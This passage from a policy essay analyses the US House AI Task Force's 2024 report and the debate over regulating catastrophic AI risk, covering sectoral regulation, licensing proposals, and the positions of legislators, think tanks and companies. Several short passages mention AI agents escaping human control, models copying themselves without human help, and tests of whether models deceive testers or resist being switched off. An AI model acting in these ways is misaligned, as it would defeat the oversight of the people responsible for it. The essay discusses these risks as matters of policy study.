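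A milder explanation is that the list, like the Task Force's sessions, was organized by policy field, and members may have assumed that committees would come across AGI while working on other issues. Either way, Obernolte described the report as a checklist for future Congresses, and AGI was not on it.

In Appendix VI, the members explained why "frontier AI" is difficult to define. The term's usual meaning is clear enough, but a law must define it precisely enough for companies to know whether they must comply, and the most advanced systems keep changing. A law that named GPT-4 or listed its abilities would have covered many ordinary products within a few years.

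Executive Order 14110 had generally required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers can estimate this figure before training begins, which makes it convenient for regulators. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a dangerous model could later fall below the threshold. When Newsom vetoed the California bill, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

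A definition based on capability would come closer to what legislators care about and would match the Task Force's advice on CBRN threats. But it would depend on tests that the members had found inadequate, and a company might not know whether the law applied until it had built the model. These problems help to explain why the members did not propose rules for frontier models. They don't rule out such rules, because legislators often choose an imperfect threshold and let an agency revise it.

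### The Senate roadmap

On the day the House report came out, the Computing Research Association described it as similar to the Senate's roadmap of May 2024. The two were close in general approach. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) explained in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the roadmap identified areas of agreement but did not propose a comprehensive AI law. The House and Senate groups both left the drafting of laws to others, and they wanted the benefits of AI as well as protection from its risks.

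The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was far shorter, at 31 pages, but gave more explicit attention to the distant future. Its theme included "minimizing the risks of AI in the near and long term", a phrase quoted by Fechner and colleagues, and it mentioned AGI. The mention of AGI is better evidence of concern about extinction than the phrase "long term", which is weak evidence because the senators used similar words in the introduction about changes to the workforce.

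A mention in a roadmap has no legal force, but advocates can build on it. A month after the senators published their roadmap, Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute released *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), a set of proposals for carrying it out. Its first policy section was headed "AGI and Testing of Advanced General-Purpose AI Systems", and later ones dealt with liability, security for computing hardware, autonomous weapons and open-source AI. The institute chose these headings itself, and its demands probably went further than the senators intended, but it could present them as a way to carry out a bipartisan document. The House report supported better testing and attention to CBRN threats, but it had no passage on AGI that advocates could use in the same way.

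The difference may be partly due to the size of the groups. The four senators who wrote the roadmap, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, had worked together on AI for nearly a year. Obernolte and Lieu needed the agreement of 24 members, including some who thought that talk of distant dangers drew attention away from present ones. The views of the other House members could have been closer to the senators'.

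## The case for acting on demonstrated harms and protecting innovation

The members justified their cautious recommendations with seven principles, on pages vi to viii of the report. They advised Congress to identify whether an AI issue is new, promote innovation, protect people against AI's risks and harms, equip the government to use AI, keep the sectoral structure of regulation, proceed incrementally, and keep humans at the centre of AI policy. The list was broad enough for members of both parties to accept. The principles on novelty, sectoral regulation and incrementalism matter most for catastrophic risk.

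### Novelty, sectors and increments

The novelty test is meant to stop Congress from passing laws that duplicate existing ones. Legislators first ask whether AI has created a new problem, significantly changed an old one, or left an old one much as it was. Forging a signature is a crime whether the forger uses a pen or an image generator, so a special law against AI forgery would probably add little.

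The argument for sectoral regulation is that existing regulators know their fields. A regulator deciding whether an AI program misses too many tumours needs to know at least as much about tumours as about AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already employs people with that knowledge, while a general AI agency would have to hire its own doctors, pilots and bankers or judge products it did not understand. According to DLA Piper, Obernolte said at the report's press conference that the FDA had issued nearly 1,000 permits for AI in medical devices. He also pointed to federal rules on self-driving cars and AI in aviation.

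The case for incrementalism starts from Lieu's admission that legislators don't know what they don't know. The members wanted Congress to take "an agile approach", passing targeted laws and regularly evaluating and updating them. Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) treated incrementalism and sectoral regulation as the document's two defining ideas. A mistake in a narrow law does limited damage, and legislators can learn from it before they write the next one, whereas a mistake in a comprehensive law could affect every industry at once.

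The approach works only if Congress passes the later laws. In a May 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, Obernolte said that Congress "can and must" adopt a federal standard for personal data that year. The bill had been in development for nearly a decade. Congress still had not passed it when the Task Force reported in December 2024, although there is far more evidence of privacy violations, and far more known victims, than there is for AI catastrophe.

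### An AI tutor for dangerous laboratory work

Suppose a company sells an AI tutor that coaches people through work with dangerous viruses. The user points a phone camera at the lab bench, and the tutor explains what went wrong and what to try next. A university might welcome it as a safe way to train new staff.

If the AI tutor only repeats what safety manuals contain, the risk from dangerous pathogens is much the same as it was before AI. Federal rules already restrict who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, and laboratories have their own safety procedures. In that case, Congress would have no reason to write a new law for the tutor.

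At the other extreme, the tutor might help a user design a virus that no living expert would know how to make. Rules based on lists of known organisms might not cover it. Most legislators would probably agree that Congress should act.

The hard case lies between these two. A person can read how to grow a virus and still fail for months, because people learn much of the technique by practicing beside an experienced colleague. This difficulty has helped protect the public. If the tutor can replace that colleague, it significantly changes an old problem without adding to scientific knowledge. So the answer depends on whether the tutor belongs in the middle category, which nobody can tell from a product description.

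Researchers could measure the tutor's marginal risk by giving beginners a harmless task that uses the same techniques, letting half of them use the tutor and the other half only the internet, and comparing how many succeed. If both groups did about equally well, existing law would probably be enough. If many more of the tutored beginners succeeded, Congress would have a reason to put duties on the company, such as checking who its customers are.

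The novelty test therefore has the merit of directing legislators to a useful experiment, but the members did not say what Congress should do before anyone has run it. A legislator who assumes that nothing has changed will leave the tutor on sale to everyone, and one who assumes the opposite may needlessly keep a good teaching tool from students. Much of the disagreement over catastrophic risk is about who should have to produce the evidence.

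### Obernolte on doomsday, licensing and a new regulator

Obernolte thought that those who want a new rule should first say what it would prevent. In March 2023 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The following week Obernolte told Fox News that even the "deep thinkers" behind the letter did not clearly understand what they feared, and asked, "What are we afraid might happen?"

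He opposed licensing for the same reason. European legislators were then considering a bill that he said would make AI developers apply to regulators for permits. Obernolte thought a similar American law would only move the problem from Congress to an agency, and he doubted officials there could do better with dangers that were "theoretical and poorly defined". He also called a pause unrealistic, since unscrupulous developers would ignore it.

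In an article for The Hill, Obernolte also argued that handing the subject to a new bureaucracy would remove "the people's most direct voice in government" from decisions about AI. Officials in existing agencies are unelected too, so this objection applies to some extent to sectoral regulation. Obernolte could answer that Congress has already defined those agencies' tasks by law, whereas a new AI regulator would have to define many of its own.

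In the same article he traced fears of evil robots, and of a nuclear apocalypse started by sentient computers, to films, sensational news and "our own worst imaginations". He called the real risks "far more abstract, but still equally concerning". He wrote about privacy breaches and disinformation, which he would raise again at the 2024 dinner, as well as disruption at work and foreign attacks on critical systems. In Fox News' *Foreign adversaries are going to develop AI for a competitive advantage*, he said the prospect of a surveillance state kept him up at night.

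Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the best reply to the point about robots. In written testimony to a Senate committee in July 2023, he said that films wrongly make machine consciousness the main worry, when "competence is the problem" (Russell, 2023). A chess program beats a human player without feeling any hostility. But legislators cannot use this comparison to identify which systems are dangerous or when they will be, so it does not answer Obernolte's complaint about vagueness.

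Obernolte's opinions changed little once he led the Task Force. At the 2024 dinner he said that the European Union had got "way out over its skis", according to the Ripon Society. He wanted legislators to agree on the harms first and then write rules against them. WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024) reported that by November he was calling his alternative a "hub and spoke" approach. Introducing the report in December, he said, "In America, we believe in regulating outcomes, not tools," and criticised countries that had created new bureaucracies and universal licensing.

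Obernolte's favourite example of sectoral regulation, the FDA's oversight of medical devices, complicates that slogan. Manufacturers need the FDA's permission to sell many of these devices, so they have to provide evidence of safety before anyone is hurt. Obernolte accepted this, and told WTOP that he could not think of a more consequential use of AI than a medical device. But he opposed extending prior approval to AI in general. Supporters of rules for frontier models could reply that a general-purpose model able to teach weapon-making is at least as consequential. Obernolte later moved some way towards their position by co-sponsoring a bill, announced by his office, on transparency from the largest developers.

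### Doubts about the research on AI safety

Some members also doubted the quality of the research behind the warnings. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, about the new AI Safety Institute. According to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), the signatories were the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders of two subcommittees. Three of the signatories, Obernolte and the Democrats Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee, joined the Task Force two months later.

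The six lawmakers wrote that findings in the field were often self-referential and had not improved through criticism by outside experts. They expected NIST to hold any research it funded to ordinary scientific standards. The complaint was reasonable, because much of the best-known work on catastrophic risk came from companies and small nonprofits that published directly online, often without independent review. The paper in the report's footnote 49 came from one of those nonprofits, which may be one reason the members called the concerns "theoretical".

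Weak research does not show that the danger is small, because poor studies can understate a risk as easily as exaggerate it. The signatories seem to have understood this and wanted better evidence. Ten weeks after the letter, Stevens and Obernolte, joined by Lofgren and Lieu, led a request to add $10 million to the budget to establish the institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

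### Witnesses who went further

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who took part in one of the Task Force's roundtables, defended a much more confident version of the view. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI is a program that people build, own and control, with no wants of its own, so the idea that it could decide to kill humanity is a category error. He asked those who predicted catastrophe for a testable hypothesis and a way to recognise approaching danger. His greatest fear was that China would lead the world in AI rather than the United States.

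Andreessen is right to ask for a test, and people who fear catastrophe can partly provide one. Researchers can check whether a model deceives its testers or tries to avoid being switched off, although no experiment can safely test whether AI would cause extinction. His claim that these fears rest on a category error is less persuasive. The chess program in Russell's example has no wants in the human sense, but it still plays to win against its opponent's wishes.

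Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has made the more careful case. He also spoke to the Task Force, on a panel with Jim Harper, who shared some of his distrust of regulation. After the meeting, Harper (2024) wrote in *AI Regulation, Preemption, and Democracy* of the need to "slow or stop the aggrandizement of federal power".

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, contrasted two starting points for policy. Under "permissionless innovation", people may develop a technology unless the government has a reason to stop them. Under the precautionary principle, they must wait for a regulator's approval. Thierer argued that precaution causes harms that are easy to overlook, including higher prices, lost jobs and products that never reach anyone. He also warned of "threat inflation", a term from the study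 of foreign policy for making a danger seem larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would justify. He thought that if experts call every new technology an existential risk, the public will stop listening when a real one appears.

Thierer did not reject precaution entirely. He wrote that "some degree of precautionary principle-based regulation may be required" for armed autonomous robots, because the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible. Some people would put advanced general-purpose AI in the same class. Thierer treated it differently mainly because officials can find and track a drone, while computer code is intangible and easy to copy. But the difficulty of enforcing a rule does not make the danger any smaller. Enforcement is also easier for frontier models than for code in general, since companies train them in large data centres full of specialised chips.

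Thierer also saw a danger in the remedies. Controls on computing power strict enough to stop AGI could require mass surveillance, and he described government control over computation and science as a "very real existential risk", in contrast to the hypothetical risk from powerful AGI. This is a serious objection to a worldwide ban, but a much weaker one to a law that requires a dozen large companies to test their models.

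Thierer addressed ten principles to the Task Force the day after its creation, then attached them to his testimony to a House Oversight subcommittee. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2024) advised the members to list existing regulatory powers before adding new ones, and to divide AI policy into "smaller, more manageable chunks". The final report strongly resembles this advice. He probably didn't have to persuade the chairman, Obernolte, whose criticism of rules "that stifle innovation by focusing on mechanisms instead of on outcomes" he quoted.

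When the report appeared, Thierer's main concern was that its members had done too little about the growing patchwork of state AI laws (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024, *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report*). The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, welcomed the report on the day of publication, saying its findings "closely align" with the Chamber's call for sector-specific regulation based on risk (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). Thierer had served on the Chamber's AI commission, so their views are not entirely independent. The Chamber's welcome is good evidence that businesses did not feel threatened by the report, but it is little evidence of whether the members had judged the risk of catastrophe correctly.

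Holders of this view usually combine several arguments that need different evidence, and a reader can accept one of them while rejecting another.

### Rules written before the danger is clear

Thierer argued that rules written too early stop people from learning by trial and error. He cited the writer J. Storrs Hall, who claimed that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Thierer later presented Colorado's AI law in the libertarian magazine Reason as a cautionary tale of lawmakers who rushed and then had to fix their own mistakes.

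To prove the general point, he would have to show that early rules do more harm than waiting. Colorado is evidence that hasty drafting does harm, but its law mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The nuclear example is closer to catastrophic risk but harder to interpret. Strict rules made power stations more expensive, and utilities built fewer of them. A fair account would have to weigh that loss against the accidents that the rules prevented, which nobody can observe.

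The best reply is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Thierer quoted: "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error." People can learn from a bad medical device by withdrawing it and compensating the victims, but they can't learn this way from a disaster that kills most of them.

Thierer answered that Bostrom himself thought halting technological development would require nearly ending invention everywhere. That is true, but Bostrom wanted governments to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people, not to halt development altogether. A modest law could follow that advice by requiring developers to test their most capable models for a few specific dangers and report the results. If the tests proved pointless, Congress could repeal the law, and some staff time would have been wasted. The argument about guesswork is therefore strong against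 detailed rules on how to build AI but much weaker against rules that produce the missing evidence.

### Compliance costs and large companies

Obernolte told WTOP that large companies such as Apple and Google have plenty of lawyers, but that excessive regulation can hurt "two guys trying to start the next Google in a garage somewhere". Andreessen made a harsher version of this argument in his essay, borrowing an economist's story about Prohibition in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol while bootleggers profited from the ban. He suggested that, in AI, some people sincerely feared disaster and some executives expected regulation to protect them from competitors.

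Evidence for this argument would be an estimate of what a particular rule would cost a small company and how many small companies it would cover. Requiring a licence for every AI product could well ruin a start-up. California's SB 1047, by contrast, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, far more than a small start-up could afford. OpenAI and Meta both opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large developers wanted such rules to exclude their rivals. Altman's earlier support for licensing fits that idea better.

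Thresholds do not fully solve this problem, because many start-ups build their products on open-weight models that larger companies publish for free. If a law made Meta liable for whatever strangers did with Llama, Meta might stop publishing it, and small companies would lose a cheap base for their products even if the law did not apply to them. This indirect effect is the strongest part of the argument as it applies to catastrophic-risk rules, and it depends heavily on what the law makes the developer responsible for.

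### Competition with China

The Chinese government would be unlikely to join an American pause, and Obernolte, Thierer and Andreessen all thought that slowing down alone would give China an advantage. In his study, Thierer called bans and pauses "largely futile" because no major power would restrict itself while its adversaries advanced. He testified to the subcommittee that it would have been a "Sputnik moment" for the United States if a Chinese company had released a major generative AI model before OpenAI did. He credited the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s for American leadership, and noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American.

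That figure is consistent with his explanation but doesn't establish it, because the United States also has a large single market, deep capital markets and universities that attract talent from abroad. For catastrophic risk, the relevant evidence is how long a given rule would delay American developers compared with their lead. A six-month pause might use up much of a short lead, while a few weeks of testing, which the main companies already did voluntarily before a release, would use up very little.

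In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on several tests, and Andreessen himself called it a Sputnik moment. American developers faced few federal rules at the time, so light regulation evidently does not guarantee a large lead. The release also supports Thierer's argument, since small delays matter more when a rival is close behind.

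Supporters of safety rules can also reply that some of these rules would help the United States compete. If Chinese spies can copy the weights of an American model, its developer's speed benefits China too. A law requiring better security for the most capable models would slow their developers slightly but make theft harder.

### Laws already in force

According to DLA Piper, Obernolte saw no need for a new law on AI-assisted theft because theft by computer is already a crime, and he wanted Congress to strengthen law enforcement instead. Thierer made the same argument about regulation. He wrote that the country never created a "Federal Computer Commission" and that it had 436 federal departments that could use product recalls, consumer protection and civil rights law against harmful AI. He thought Congress should give those agencies a chance to work before adding another.

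The argument is strong for fraud, discrimination and faulty products, where an agency has the authority to act and victims can complain to it. Preventing mass-casualty misuse would require an agency that could examine a model before someone used it to kill people. Federal law already bans making biological weapons, and prosecutors could use it against a terrorist who made one with a chatbot's help, but in 2024 no federal regulator could order the chatbot's developer to test it beforehand. Criminal penalties may not deter attackers who expect to die, and a recall cannot retrieve model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

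Obernolte conceded part of this, saying in remarks reported by MeriTalk that sectoral regulation "will only work if we empower those sectoral regulators with the resources and tools" they need. He wanted the AI Safety Institute to lead on testing standards. The institute is a plausible candidate for the hub in his "hub and spoke" approach, since it could have developed tests for the FDA and other agencies to apply in their own fields. But there would still have been no agency to apply the tests to general-purpose models.

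Existing law covers loss of control even less well, because there may be no criminal to prosecute. Biden's short-lived executive order created the main federal requirement to report the safety tests of a model that evaded instructions.

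## The case for rules aimed at catastrophic risk

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, responded to the Task Force's report on the day it came out. In *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report* (2024), the group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the report a landmark and welcomed its support for AI standards, testing and research. He also backed a recommendation on human control of nuclear weapons, but expressed "serious reservations" about the members' neglect of catastrophic risks.

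Green-Lowe argued that the task force, in its passages on CBRN weapons, implicitly assumed that AI would never be able to coach terrorists or rogue states effectively. This overstates what the members wrote. They advised Congress to evaluate CBRN threats by capability and to keep monitoring open models, which would make little sense if they thought AI could never gain that ability. A fairer criticism is that they did not plan what to do if it did.

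His complaint that the members did not discuss advanced AI agents escaping human control is harder to answer. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, such as by searching the web, writing a program and running it. The closest the members came to discussing such an escape was a footnoted mention of "theoretical safety concerns".

The Center also based its criticism on the members' own principles. The members had acknowledged that AI brings some "truly new" risks because it can do things that earlier technology could not, and their novelty test implies that Congress should consider new law for such risks. But Green-Lowe found too little in the body of the report about how or when Congress would write it. This is a good criticism because it relies on the members' own test and their concession that some risks meet it, and requires no belief in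 any particular catastrophe.

The task force's members neither endorsed "AI doom" scenarios nor argued against them. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collects fifteen statements, including one in which Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, praised the members for "rejecting alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios". Chilson and Green-Lowe agreed on roughly what the report contained, and both probably read too much into its silence on these scenarios.

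In February 2024 Green-Lowe had hoped the Task Force would see the need for more visibility into frontier AI development, technical expertise in government, incentives for safety, and "clear mechanisms to halt the development of unsafe AI", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on the Creation of a House AI Task Force* (2024). The members' support for evaluation standards could help with visibility and expertise, but they recommended no way to halt a dangerous project. Even so, a month after the report, the Center's *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025) called for the group to continue.

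### The Center's proposed regulator

The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to create a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Administration. Eight months before the Task Force's report, it had published a model bill that any legislator could adopt. The Center's *Release* (2024) summarises the bill, which combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, liability, whistleblower protection and emergency powers. *RTFB*, by the sympathetic blogger thezvi, goes through the bill section by section and shows how the agency would have worked.

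The bill sorted AI systems into tiers of concern. A model trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would initially have counted as low concern, and its developer would have had no duties. That threshold is a hundredth of the one Biden's executive order generally used for reporting. Above it, a developer would have had to register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer would have had to report the result and stop training, because the model would have moved to the high-concern tier.

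A company training a successor to GPT-4 in that tier would have needed separate permits for the computing hardware, for training the model, for holding the weights and for releasing it. Its training application would have set out the model's maximum intended capabilities, why the company thought them safe, and its precautions against the model escaping during training. A panel of three randomly chosen officials would normally have decided within 60 days, and could have refused the permit or attached conditions, such as an outside audit. The company could have appealed to a board and then to the courts.

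In reviewing an application to release the model, officials would have considered whether the model could help with bioweapons or hacking, and whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Green-Lowe later found both dangers missing from the Task Force's work.

Anyone who trained a model after the agency had rejected the application could have faced 10 to 25 years in prison. In an AI emergency, the president could have suspended permits, seized model weights or ordered a general moratorium for up to a year, or longer if Congress consented.

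Obernolte's objection to "a brand new bureaucracy and a universal licensing requirement", which The Hill reported, applies only partly to this bill. The Center did want a new bureaucracy, but its licensing was far from universal. Low-concern systems needed no permit, and specialised tools for tasks such as weather forecasting and fraud detection could use a form of less than two pages. Obernolte also argued that the FDA knows more about medical devices than a general AI agency would. That is a weak objection to this bill, which left medical devices to the FDA and dealt mainly with models that no agency covered.

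Other objections are stronger. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would make people ask the government's permission before publishing. thezvi dismissed this as crying wolf but worried that officials could score a company partly on its reputation, which might let an administration deny permits to a developer it disliked or shut out newcomers. The bill also left the agency to write much of the scoring system, so a developer could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved.

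Open-weight models would have had particular trouble under the bill. It directed officials to weigh the benefits of open development and make no automatic decisions. But it also called for every applicant to provide a plan to monitor the model and shut it down if necessary, which nobody can do once the weights are published. thezvi concluded that no high-concern model could sensibly pass with open weights. He thought this was the right policy, but anyone who shared the Task Force's view of open models would see it as a reason to reject the bill.

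The Center narrowed its proposal in April 2025, four months after the Task Force finished. The new version exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would check the largest general-purpose models, and the new agency would review the audits before issuing a permit to deploy (Center for AI Policy, 2025). This largely answers Obernolte's concern for two people in a garage. But developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given ability, so a dangerous model might eventually cost much less than $1 billion to train, and its developer could be exempt.

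Nobody had tried a regulator of this kind, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, praised the Task Force for avoiding "untested ideas", according to Iyer and Hendrix. The Center for AI Policy also had smaller requests. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) describes its July 2024 package, which covered cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. The Center hoped to build consensus on these issues in an election year.

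A few senators were willing to go further than the Task Force. Within days of the report, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King introduced a bill to protect the country against AI-supported CBRN and cyber threats. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, Green-Lowe called it the first federal bill with robust oversight of frontier systems. The choice of an existing department was also consistent with the view of an adviser thezvi had consulted about the Center's bill, who knew how government worked and thought an established agency would handle the administrative burden better.

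### What the worried witnesses wanted

Several of the Task Force's own guests shared the Center's fear of catastrophe, but they disagreed about the remedy.

Max Tegmark's position was the closest to the Center's. He proposed a central federal authority and opposed granting licences to systems that people could not control. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, also addressed dangers that the Center's bill mostly left aside. In its recommendations to Congress after the Senate roadmap, it asked for a legal requirement to keep nuclear launch systems separate from CJADC2, a Pentagon project meant to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces. It also wanted to replace the Pentagon's standard for autonomous weapons, "appropriate levels of human judgment", with "meaningful human control". The Task Force had asked Congress only to continue overseeing the Pentagon's policies.

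Anthropic, where Jack Clark ran policy, proposed much lighter regulation. On 31 October 2024, seven weeks before the Task Force reported, it called for narrowly targeted rules and urged governments to act within eighteen months. Under its proposal, the law would require developers of the most capable models to publish their safety policies and the results of their risk evaluations, and would give the government some way to check their accuracy. Companies would still decide whether to release a model. This probably reflects Clark's own position.

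Anthropic cited benchmark results to argue that rules were urgent. In October 2023 its best model could solve about 2% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. A year later a newer model solved 49%. The company argued that models' abilities in cyberattacks and biology could grow as quickly. The figures are strong evidence of rapid progress in programming, but weaker evidence about biology, where an attacker also has to handle materials and equipment. Anthropic had a commercial interest in rules that matched its existing practice, although it was also asking the government to check the company's claims.

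Sam Altman's initial position was closer to Tegmark's. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain capability level and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Gorrell noted in *Notable Figures In AI Sign Tweet-Length Open Letter Warning Extinction* that Altman wanted this regime only "as we head toward AGI". Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction alongside researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

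By late 2024, OpenAI was asking for less regulation than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed in his 2023 testimony. It supported a Senate bill to give a basis in law to the AI Safety Institute, which could test models but not license them. It also opposed California's SB 1047, partly because it wanted Congress rather than a state to make rules for frontier models. That argument does not show that Altman had abandoned his proposal for federal licensing, but in practice OpenAI was now supporting voluntary tests. Legislators who had cited his testimony as proof that the industry wanted strict regulation had lost some of their best evidence.

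Helen Toner's case for rules did not depend on how likely catastrophe was. In a 2024 TED talk she argued that governments could begin to govern AI even though experts disagreed about where it was heading. That September she told a Senate subcommittee that companies were seriously trying to build AGI. Her recommendations, which included disclosure by developers, outside audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, were meant to be useful under several forecasts. This is the easiest position to reconcile with the Task Force's caution, because a member who thought disaster very unlikely could still support an audit for the information it produced.

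The members therefore had a range of options. Anthropic's transparency law and Toner's audits would not have required a new licensing agency or stopped a start-up from launching a product, so objections to licensing do not explain why the members recommended neither.

### Members who shared the worry

Almost two years before he presented the report, Lieu (2023) called for "a dedicated agency to regulate A.I." in *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*. He cited the FDA as a precedent, arguing that the country had created it even though the effects of drugs on the human body were complicated and poorly understood.

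His main reason was that he thought it "virtually impossible" for Congress to pass a separate law for each use of AI. He and his staff had spent more than two years writing one bill on police use of facial recognition. An agency would have experts, move faster and be able to reverse its mistakes. This approach is close to the opposite of the Task Force's incrementalism.

Lieu's signature on the Center for AI Safety's statement is clearer evidence that he took the risk of extinction seriously than the essay he wrote four months earlier. The essay opens with autonomous weapons in the streets and devastating cyberattacks, but ChatGPT wrote that paragraph at his request. His own examples were a multicar crash that injured nine people after a Tesla braked suddenly, social media that radicalised terrorists, and facial recognition that works less well on darker skin.

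He also introduced two relevant bills that spring, one on nuclear weapons and one to create a commission:

| Bill | House sponsors | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, April 2023 | Lieu, Beyer and the Republican Ken Buck | Barred federal money for autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons, or choose their targets, without meaningful human control |
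| National AI Commission Act, June 2023 | Lieu, Buck and Anna Eshoo | Created an expert commission to recommend how the government should regulate AI |

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu described the nuclear bill as a safeguard against a future change in policy that would let AI make launch decisions. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and bills, lists the measure as defunct. The bill was a precise rule against a catastrophe that had never happened, and it had sponsors from both parties, so at least some legislators were willing to act before harm could be demonstrated. It was an easy case, though, because the government owns the nuclear weapons, the rule would have cost companies almost nothing, and hardly anyone wanted a computer to decide on a launch.

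The commission was to review existing regulation, recommend any necessary new office and develop a risk-based framework, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023). The Senate and the House would each have appointed six members and the president eight, and the commission would have had two years to report, according to The New Republic's *There's a Lot We Don't Know*. The Task Force did some of the same work in ten months, but its members were legislators who needed one another's agreement and had their committees' interests to protect. The commission would have consisted of outside experts explicitly instructed to consider a new office.

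Beyer's remark about odds of one in a thousand made him the clearest advocate among the members for paying attention to existential risk. Besides the nuclear bill, he and Eshoo introduced a bill in December 2023 to make developers of large general-purpose models disclose more about their training data and the models' limitations. These disclosures would have helped people looking for bias or copyright infringement as much as those worried about disaster.

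Bill Foster and Sara Jacobs do not fit easily on this side, because a member could want stronger AI rules in general without giving priority to rules against catastrophe. Foster regretted, or at least noticed, that the report had become less specific about legislation, but his remark did not single out frontier models. Jacobs was one of the members who thought the largest risk was drawing attention away from present harms.

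### How they could sign the report

Lieu had explained much of his reasoning before the Task Force existed. His 2023 essay conceded that going from almost no regulation to a whole agency "would not pass Congress" and that Congress would have to work in steps. Later that year he told TIME that Congress could already legislate on "certain discrete problems". He also said the United States should avoid rules that would harm innovation if other countries were not adopting them, "unless we actually have to". The Task Force's report recommended targeted laws and rejected a new agency, which was less than he had asked for but consistent with those remarks.

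The members also described the report as a beginning, writing that nobody could reasonably expect a law passed that year to be Congress's "last word on AI policy", a passage quoted by Fox News. Someone who wanted a frontier regulator could sign the report without giving up the idea. Obernolte had said that the members did not need to agree on everything at once. The report endorsed no specific bill, so Lieu did not have to vote against his own commission or Beyer against his own transparency rules.

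Unanimity also had some value for this group. In December 2024 Republicans were about to control the House, the Senate and the White House. Democrats who refused to sign would have lost a document in which Republicans supported evaluation standards and attention to CBRN threats, and would probably have gained nothing stronger. This is an inference from their situation, and no member seems to have said it so bluntly.

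The compromise still had a drawback, because the signatures of members worried about catastrophic risk gave other people a reason to believe that even they thought the sectoral approach was sufficient. Chilson's statement shows how quickly that interpretation could spread.

### The argument and the replies to it

The argument for acting early begins with the size of the possible harm. If a disaster that killed everyone in the United States had a one in a thousand chance of happening, the odds Beyer used as an example, the expected loss in a population of about 340 million would be 340,000 lives. That is more than eight times the number of people who die on American roads in a year, and governments spend a great deal on road safety. Companies also have too little reason to prevent the disaster themselves, because a company can lose no more than it owns and everyone else bears the rest. Green-Lowe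 similarly argued that private companies lack the right incentives to address the risk fully.

Critics can reply that nobody measured the one-in-a-thousand probability. Almost any precaution looks worthwhile if its supporters may multiply an enormous harm by a probability they made up, and a rule that delays a useful medicine also leads to deaths. This is a sound reason to distrust the exact figure, but a less convincing reason to treat the probability as zero when some leading researchers think it is much higher than one in a thousand. The calculation can probably justify a cheap testing requirement, but it cannot justify a general moratorium.

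The evidence is weak, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from that. Because the Task Force found that tests of AI were immature, supporters of early rules say the lack of demonstrated danger does little to reassure them. Obernolte replied by asking what exactly people were afraid of. If every failure to find a danger only shows that the tests are poor, no evidence could count against regulation, and an agency could not tell whether its rules were working. Chilson praised the Task Force for seeking evidence-based testing and complained that current evaluations relied more on "vibes" than on verifiable results.

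Supporters and sceptics of such rules should both want better evidence, and they mostly disagree about who must produce it. Chilson wanted industry to lead testing. But the companies hold the models, the results and the records of near misses, and they can withhold anything embarrassing. A law requiring disclosure would give sceptics the data they ask for, and its supporters would have to accept that the data might show that the danger is small.

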